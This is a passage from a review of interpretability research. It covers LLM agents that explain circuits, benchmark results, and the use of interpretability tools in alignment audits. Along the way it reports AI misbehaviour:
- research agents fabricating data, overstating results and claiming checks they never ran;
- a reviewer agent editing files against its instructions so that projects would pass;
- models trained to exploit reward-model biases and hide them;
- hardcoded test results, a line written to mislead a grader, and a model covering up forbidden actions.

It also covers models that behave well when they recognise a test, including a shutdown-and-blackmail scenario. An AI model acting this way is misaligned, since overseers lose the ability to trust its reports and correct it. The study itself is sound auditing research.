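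People who analyse circuits by hand can use neurons instead of transcoder features to avoid the risk that a transcoder has learned a different mechanism from the model's own. They still have to explain attention, choose groups and test the result by intervention. Using neurons may also add work, because a transcoder feature can combine what many neurons do. It isn't yet known which unit gives the better explanation. Researchers could settle this by tracing the same behaviour with both and comparing how well each account predicts new interventions.

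## Agents that carry out circuit analysis

Comparing neurons with features on new interventions would take many experiments. Cammarata wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", which means having AI agents do much of the work. An interpretability agent is a language model that plans experiments on a subject model, runs them with tools and revises its explanation based on the results. MAIA and SAGE do this for single neurons and features. Newer agents try to explain what each part of a circuit does, which people have to work out themselves when they use search methods such as ACDC.

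### The loop and the tools

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 prompts for a task and a list of the parts in a circuit that researchers have already located, and it studies one part at a time. It has four tools:

- Attention patterns show how much a head attends from one word to each earlier word.
- The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix, which shows which words that activation already favours.
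- Activation patching works on any pair of prompts, including prompts that the agent writes itself.
- A token counter numbers the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can choose where to intervene.

The agent starts with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and chooses the next experiments, giving a reason for each. It stops when it gives a final description without asking for more experiments. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude then sorts the parts into groups with similar descriptions.

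Some of the agent's experiments resemble those a person might run. To test whether a head in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit depended on human names, the agent replaced the people in the prompt with a company sending a proposal to a client. In another prompt, it had both people do something, so that it was less obvious who would receive the object.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which separates observation from testing more strictly. HyVE first writes Python code to observe a part, then proposes a hypothesis. Before it intervenes, it must write down what the hypothesis predicts and which result would refute it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times per part. If no hypothesis survives,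 it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

One of its test cases, like the compiled transformer in Miller and colleagues' study, outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". For the letters c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In one run, the agent found that the first MLP layer's output had a different size at "x" than at other letters, and it hypothesised that the layer marks each "x". It planned to test this by swapping the layer's activations between the two kinds of letter. If the hypothesis is right, giving "a" the activation of "x" should change the last output from 1/3 to 2/3, and giving "x" the activation of another letter should make every output 0.

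### Six circuits that people had explained

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on the six published circuits they had collected. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each to one of the human descriptions for the same circuit. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the description of the group that the explained part belonged to.

The agent was compared with a one-shot version that could not choose its own experiments. In that version, Claude received the results of all the tools on ten prompts, with patching from ten randomly chosen prompts, and wrote its explanation in one pass.

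Both versions came fairly close to the human analyses, but neither matched them consistently. Although the agent could run its own experiments, it did only about as well as the one-shot version. The test may partly explain this, because the judge chose from only two to seven descriptions per circuit. A vague explanation could still be matched to the right description, and a more precise one would score no higher. For the greater-than circuit, which has two groups, random matching would be right about half the time. Haklay and colleagues add that the score doesn't reflect how an explanation was produced. The agent checked its hypotheses on new prompts, which the one-shot version could not do.

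The human descriptions can be wrong too. In Pythia-160M's IOI circuit, earlier researchers had labelled one head in layer 2 a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may follow the pattern more often on IOI prompts, but the label is at best incomplete. An agent that described the head accurately could still lose a point for disagreeing with the label. Several heads in the entity-tracking circuit also did not consistently match their published description.

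### Recall from training data

Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could already give one set of answers, those for the IOI circuit, without seeing any experimental results. When asked about the circuit, it listed the classes of heads, what they do, and many of the individual heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

Claude's explanations gave little sign that it had memorised the published analysis. Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, although one from the one-shot version included "name mover". Neither version reproduced the published analysis perfectly. An agent can also guess well without having memorised a circuit. For entity tracking, Claude proposed an algorithm close to the published one without running an experiment.

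To find out how much Claude depended on the experiments, the researchers mixed the tools' true results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 Claude received the true results, and at α = 1 it received only shuffled ones. For both the agent and the one-shot version, accuracy on the IOI circuit barely changed at lower noise levels but dropped substantially above α = 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

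The good performance at moderate noise is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.60 of its attention, and shuffling swaps this value with another word's 0.05. At α = 0.6, "Mary" gets 0.27 and the other word gets 0.38, which is misleading on a single prompt. But if shuffling favours a different word on each prompt, the correct name will still stand out because it scores fairly high every time. Claude may have found the pattern this way, or it may have used its memory to fill in what the noise had hidden, and the experiment can't show which.

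### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, giving one the other's weights should barely change the model's output. The test swaps the weights that determine where a head attends separately from the weights that determine what it copies. The distance between two heads is

½ × (√D(attend) + √D(copy)),

where each D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a swap.

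In a good grouping, heads should be close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. For a head with an average distance a to its own group and b to the nearest other group, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the head scores 0.33. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table gives average scores for five of the circuits, with the best single run in brackets.

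| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

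The agent's average was higher than the one-shot version's on both IOI circuits and slightly lower on the other three, so autonomy gave no consistent gain in this test either. Both did much worse than the experts on entity tracking, the task with the largest circuit and the largest model. Even the best runs scored below zero on it.

The experts' own scores are low, especially for coloured objects. The published groups may overlap, or the test may miss some similarities. Heads in different layers may need different weights to do the same job, because the residual stream changes from layer to layer.

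Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings in every circuit except Pythia's. Researchers can therefore run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the highest score, even for a circuit that nobody has explained. They still have to check the groups' labels separately, because the score doesn't depend on them.

### Small circuits with known answers

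Khan and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 small circuits with 163 labelled parts. Each circuit began as a short program that software had compiled into a transformer. Researchers had then retrained the transformer so that its weights looked more natural while each part kept its role. The correct role of each part therefore follows from the program, which avoids disputes about the right answer. Khan and colleagues left out two IOI circuits because an agent might remember the published analysis.

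HyVE has to describe each part, give it one of five tags (mapper, aggregator, combiner, router or indicator), and work out what the whole circuit computes. In the example about the letter "x", the MLP layer that marks each "x" is an indicator, and the attention head that turns the marks into a proportion is an aggregator. Two language models grade each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade is rescaled to a score from 0 to 1.

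| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tags are the easiest to get right. Mappers make up 72 of the 163 parts, so tagging every part "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The best average score for description quality was 0.59, only slightly better than "partly right". Most circuits were also very small, with an average of 1.94 parts.

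The figure of 83% for task descriptions is poor evidence that the agent studied the circuits, because the agent also receives examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs and can sometimes guess the task from those alone. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both described the task correctly 77% of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it never loaded the model.

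People rated HyVE's work on 17 parts to find where its analyses went wrong. With the three closed models, its first hypotheses almost always followed from the observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2. Problems usually arose when HyVE tested these hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, rated 1.71, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were rated only 1.24. Typical coding errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions that were off by one because the agent had not counted the marker at the start of the text.

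A badly planned test can seem to confirm a false hypothesis. One agent studying a circuit that detects spam keywords hypothesised that an MLP layer combined information from earlier words. The layer actually detected keywords one at a time. The agent planned to patch the layer, ablate one neuron and check whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the layer matters, but not that it combines information from earlier words.

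Testing improved the explanations modestly. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Description quality fell by at most 0.07. Most of the score came from observation and a good first guess, which may be why Haklay and colleagues' one-shot version did so well. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct guess needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as an explanation. On a new circuit with no known answers, such tests would be the only way to tell good guesses from bad ones.

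### Adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. The paper describing this circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models behind HyVE, so their training data was less likely to include it. The circuit's ten parts include late MLP layers and attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token. Some heads look important through the logit lens but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. Khan and colleagues used their own interventions to work out reference roles, and three people rated HyVE's descriptions.

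| Model behind HyVE | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions for the small circuits and by far the worst for this one. It often treated logit lens results as evidence that a part caused the answer, although they show only what the part's activation favours. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that results on compiled circuits may not predict results on real ones well. Claude's result is the best evidence so far that an agent can explain a circuit in a model of this size if someone has already located the parts.

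### Agents that read attribution graphs

HyVE and the agent from Haklay and colleagues both study one part at a time. Tan and colleagues' system, Circuit Oracle, instead starts with an attribution graph. A user asks a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and several language model agents follow the graph's connections to find an answer. For each kind of question, the system needs written instructions and tools, such as steering, but no further training.

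Tan and colleagues tested it on three tasks:

- finding irrelevant features that a classifier depends on
- naming the secret word of "taboo" models
- changing features so that a model complies with requests it would normally refuse

On each task, Circuit Oracle matched or outperformed methods designed for that task. Researchers can check the outcomes of these tasks without a published human analysis, which avoids one of the problems Haklay and colleagues found. However, the competing methods did not use attribution graphs, so the results show that an agent can get useful information from a graph, but not how its reading of the graph compares with an expert's. An agent that follows connections is also limited by what the graph leaves unexplained, such as error nodes and attention.

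### Searching a dictionary of 131,072 features

Sometimes researchers need one feature to monitor or steer, and the hard part is finding it. In September 2026, a different group from the one behind Circuit Oracle tested ten agents on this task in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026). An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It can write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activate, or measure particular features on them, before submitting one feature. Experts chose a reference feature for each of the 20 concepts.

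The overall score is the average of three parts. The rank score measures how strongly the feature is active on the concept compared with all the others in the dictionary. If r is the feature's average rank and r(expert) is that of the reference feature,

rank score = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r + r(expert)).

The activation score measures how well the feature's activations separate texts that express the concept from unrelated texts and near misses, such as English texts about Portuguese. It is 100 for perfect separation and 0 for chance. For the steering score, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the model's output. The score is the rating with steering minus the rating for ordinary output or for steering in a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of the maximum rating.

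| Feature chosen by | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 85.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |

The top three agents are too close to rank, since their scores varied by up to about two points between runs. All of them found features that respond quite selectively to the concept, but steering with these features was only about half as effective as steering with the features experts chose.

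Tan and colleagues interpret this gap as a weakness in the agents' ability to find features with causal effects. But the agents could measure only activations during the search, so they couldn't test steering before submitting a feature. Some of the reference features came from public steering presets, which people presumably chose because they steer well. One would expect such a gap when agents choose features by their inputs alone, and it doesn't show how well the same agents would do with a steering tool.

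The rank score can also be harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference feature (88.8 to 85.0). But its rank score was only 3.97, meaning its average rank was about 49 times that of the reference feature. A feature ranked 49th is still in the top 0.04% of a dictionary this large.

The search records are more informative than the totals. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "copycat killer" (44.0) and "catalytic converter" (24.5), concluded that it detected the letters "cat", and rejected it. In two other searches, the agents designed suitable experiments but misread the results. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 compared equivalent sentences in different languages, but submitted a feature that was more active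 on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, chose one with an activation of 70.3 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed this activation as negligible in its report.

### Checking the agents' research

Misreadings like these are easy to find when a benchmark has reference answers, but in open-ended research somebody has to compare the agent's report with its code and data. Goodfire, which uses agents for its own interpretability work, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) that they are generally biased towards optimism. Its agents sometimes made up data when a bug prevented them from getting real results. They described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy that was due to an error. Goodfire has other agents criticise the results, but says that human checking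 is the main limit on how many experiments it can use.

Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) found in *MechEvalAgent* that agents sometimes reported ablations that their code showed they had not run, and described checks as causal when the checks involved no intervention. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) gave an example from an IOI-style task in which the agent's "validation" of a component only checked whether the component's name was in a list. Someone reading only the report would have no reason to doubt such a claim.

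MechEvalAgent, which the three researchers built to catch such problems, is itself an agent. It checks whether a project's conclusions match its evidence, reruns the code, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten.

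More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. Many of these failures were minor, such as missing packages, and the human projects had them too. Others undermined the conclusions:

- An agent that replicated the IOI analysis wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit. The circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means that it slightly preferred the wrong name.
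- An agent that studied how models handle unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit. Ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts.
- An agent that replicated the acronym circuit reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full data, the correlation was 0.72. The mistake made the result look worse, so not every undisclosed shortcut is an attempt to look successful.

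Bai and colleagues suspect that the IOI agent relied on its memory of the published conclusion. If so, recall can do more harm in an open report than in Haklay and colleagues' test, because it can lead an agent to ignore its own results.

Human experts reviewed the same 30 projects and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its overall agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could read only the final report or could not run the code. It usually reviewed an agent's project in under half an hour, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

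Some of the 51 additional problems are minor or uncertain. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it, which increases the number of reported problems. Some disagreements were about repeated blocks of code, which the experts didn't consider a fault. Only one expert reviewed each project, and the experts also co-wrote the study. Even so, the worst errors are easy to verify once someone points them out, and pointing them out is probably the most useful thing an automatic reviewer can do.

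The reviewer can also be too optimistic. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes played down negative evidence or edited a project's files so that the project would pass, although its instructions forbade editing them. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and had another agent check its replications. Tan says researchers don't yet know how to evaluate a reviewer like this.

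## What each method has contributed to safety audits

In an alignment audit, researchers look for hidden goals, deception and other unwanted tendencies in a model, often before its release. They rarely know what they are looking for, or whether they have missed something. To test their methods, they hold auditing games, in which one group gives a model a secret flaw and another tries to find it.

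### A model that exploits its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues published one such game in 2025. The target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits faults in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the game's designers first trained the target on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide its reasons.

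An auditor can easily notice that the target adds chocolate to a recipe where it doesn't belong. To win the game, the auditor has to find the common cause of this and the target's other odd behaviours, which is that the target knows about these biases and exploits them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams did so. But people can't play again once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools.

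The agent won the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When the researchers combined the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. They had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

### Which tools found the cause

Bricken and colleagues' agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. That would limit its practical use, because harmful training data may be extremely rare, or a problem may not come from any particular data.

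They therefore trained a new SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. An NLA describes activations in words. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the published game. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. Some of their results appear only in Anthropic's account for general readers.

| Auditor | Tools | Wins |
|---|---|---|
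| Human teams | Various | 3 of 4 |
| One agent, 2025 | Chat, training-data search, interpretability tools | 13% |
| Many agents combined, 2025 | The same | 42% |
| One agent, 2026 | NLA, no training data | 12–15% |
| One agent, 2026 | Other interpretability tools, no training data | Under 3% |

The 2025 and 2026 rates aren't comparable, because the auditor model, its software and the grading all changed. Within the 2026 study, the NLA clearly helped. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of the response and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help in any condition.

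Plain search worked well when agents could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and adding the NLA brought no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. In that condition, the NLA helped agents find the reason for the odd behaviours, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the behaviours.

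The NLA had one advantage over the SAE: it began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. Auditors would build an NLA for a real model the same way, so the advantage is realistic. But because of those traces, "no training data" is true only of the NLA's own training and the agent's searches.

The grading also calls for some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each report had identified the cause. The 2025 grader had given too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule to credit it. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with them. The new rule is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence that an NLA provides. At the NLA agents' success rate, only about three of those 22 reports would have been successes, which is very few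 for setting the boundary between success and failure.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can't tell which tools work in general by auditing a single model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from confessing.

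The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct. The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer.

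| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use a model's internals helped the auditor on one kind of model, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against confession was stronger, they made the auditor slightly worse. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. Each tool had only 224 runs on that group, so a gain of that size could easily be chance.

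One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with prefilling by a helper.

Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features related to competitive programming were active, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. A stronger auditor might make better use of such clues. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test NLAs. Their models may also be unusually easy to interpret, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in activations.

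The simplest method is to ask the model about any hidden behaviour. The models often revealed it before they were trained not to confess, but did so much less often afterwards, especially those that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. Direct questions are therefore worth trying first, but a denial is weak evidence.

### NLA findings in audits of Claude

Anthropic has used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The clearest result concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed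 "vodka" to "champagne".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. These examples support the finding much more strongly than the descriptions alone do, although a direct test would be to retrain the model without them.

In the Mythos Preview audit, the model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. Someone who read only the program might well have suspected the same.

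Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs didn't improve predictions about prompt edits. They point out that most case studies in Anthropic's safety reports don't compare the tool's findings with what the transcript already showed, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. Many of the reports' claims also imply a cause. For example, the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it not seen the bypass as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment supports them. They also note that they tested simpler behaviours than those in the reports, so their result doesn't rule out that the tools help with more complex ones.

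### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Auditors call this recognition evaluation awareness and can miss it if the model doesn't mention its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him. In one transcript, its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

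To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used the NLA to describe the activation at each token. They then used a grader model to flag descriptions that referred to a test, and counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions was flagged. Two of the researchers checked the grader on 186 descriptions and agreed with it on 97% of them.

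Nobody can observe what the model really suspects, so the researchers changed three things that should affect it:

- **Tests or real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. It was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but under 1% on ordinary conversations.
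- **Steering.** Adding a direction associated with being in a test raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These results support the measure, but each has another possible explanation. The first and third comparisons also change the text, so an NLA that recognised the style of a benchmark and guessed the rest would produce the same pattern. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but it adds the testing direction to the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA's explanation could mention testing even if the model's expectations hadn't changed. On three other evaluations, subtracting the direction also made the model mention tests less often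 in its own words, which is better evidence that the direction affects the model's suspicion.

The researchers estimated the noise floor from 50 transcripts of real programming work. The grader flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% isn't clearly different from real use. The figures of 16% and 26% are more convincing.

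The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has a probability p of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance that a transcript with n descriptions counts as aware is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5%, this is 5% for 10 tokens, 22% for 50 and 39% for 100, even though the model is the same in all three cases. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it was below the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often misses the relevant passage. Even tokens next to such a passage had descriptions that didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and don't take 20% to mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

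A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question may lead the model to notice clues it had not put together before, and that a deceptive model could lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might work. A probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples.

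An even simpler method produced the most consequential result on evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about real use. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The method used no labels, verbalisers or circuits, and SAE features did no better. The main uncertainty is whether some of the 8% was a side effect of the steering.

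### What circuit tracing added

Circuit tracing has played a smaller part in these audits, mostly as a check on other methods. In the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the tool's result.

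An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect one another and the output, supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool ran. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both the tool's result and its own, but more strongly to its own. The NLA could describe each activation separately, but only the graph compared their influence on the answer. Neither method settled whether the omission was deceptive. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to hide it.

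Earlier work on internal mechanisms also helped in the auditing game. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias in a layer just before the target model's midpoint, often active at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA at that layer. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so the choice of layer probably affected whether the agent could win. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have this earlier finding.

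### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from attempting near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they learned little from these measurements about whether SAEs were useful.

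The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to outperform other classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget information. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. Linear probes and steering vectors work better for detecting or changing a concept that researchers can already name. The auditing game results are only partly consistent with these claims, since the generic SAE failed to suggest the hypothesis that mattered.

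The team gives three other reasons. SAEs still make substantial errors. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts can take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. Important behaviours now involve long reasoning and many uses of tools, which existing methods handle badly. The team now starts from a measurable task related to safety and tries prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's reasoning before anything more complicated.

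Probes also need little enough compute to monitor a model continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting a faulty reward instead of doing its task. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result. A probe can also only detect what its makers chose to look for, so it can't replace the open-ended search in an audit.

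Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms. It now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

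Lindsey's reasons concern newer models more than the failure of older methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, auditors will learn less from transcripts, which have so far been hard for interpretability tools to outperform. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

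### The case for full understanding

Some researchers, including Leo Gao, still defend the ambitious programme. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* discusses Gao's defence alongside DeepMind's position. The programme would be more feasible if, as Cammarata claims, most neurons are already understandable.

A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers can almost never predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have planned their work around its later applications. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to comparing interpretability with simpler methods. If interpretability has to beat them on every task, only work that improves a score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

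*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious work could lead to guarantees, for example that a model honestly reports its beliefs. Current audits are far from providing such guarantees. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor would find the motive 15% of the time if it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%.

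A full account of the model would in principle do much better, but so far researchers have such guarantees only for very small networks, such as some trained on group multiplication. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, and that researchers should judge it by its results on practical tasks.
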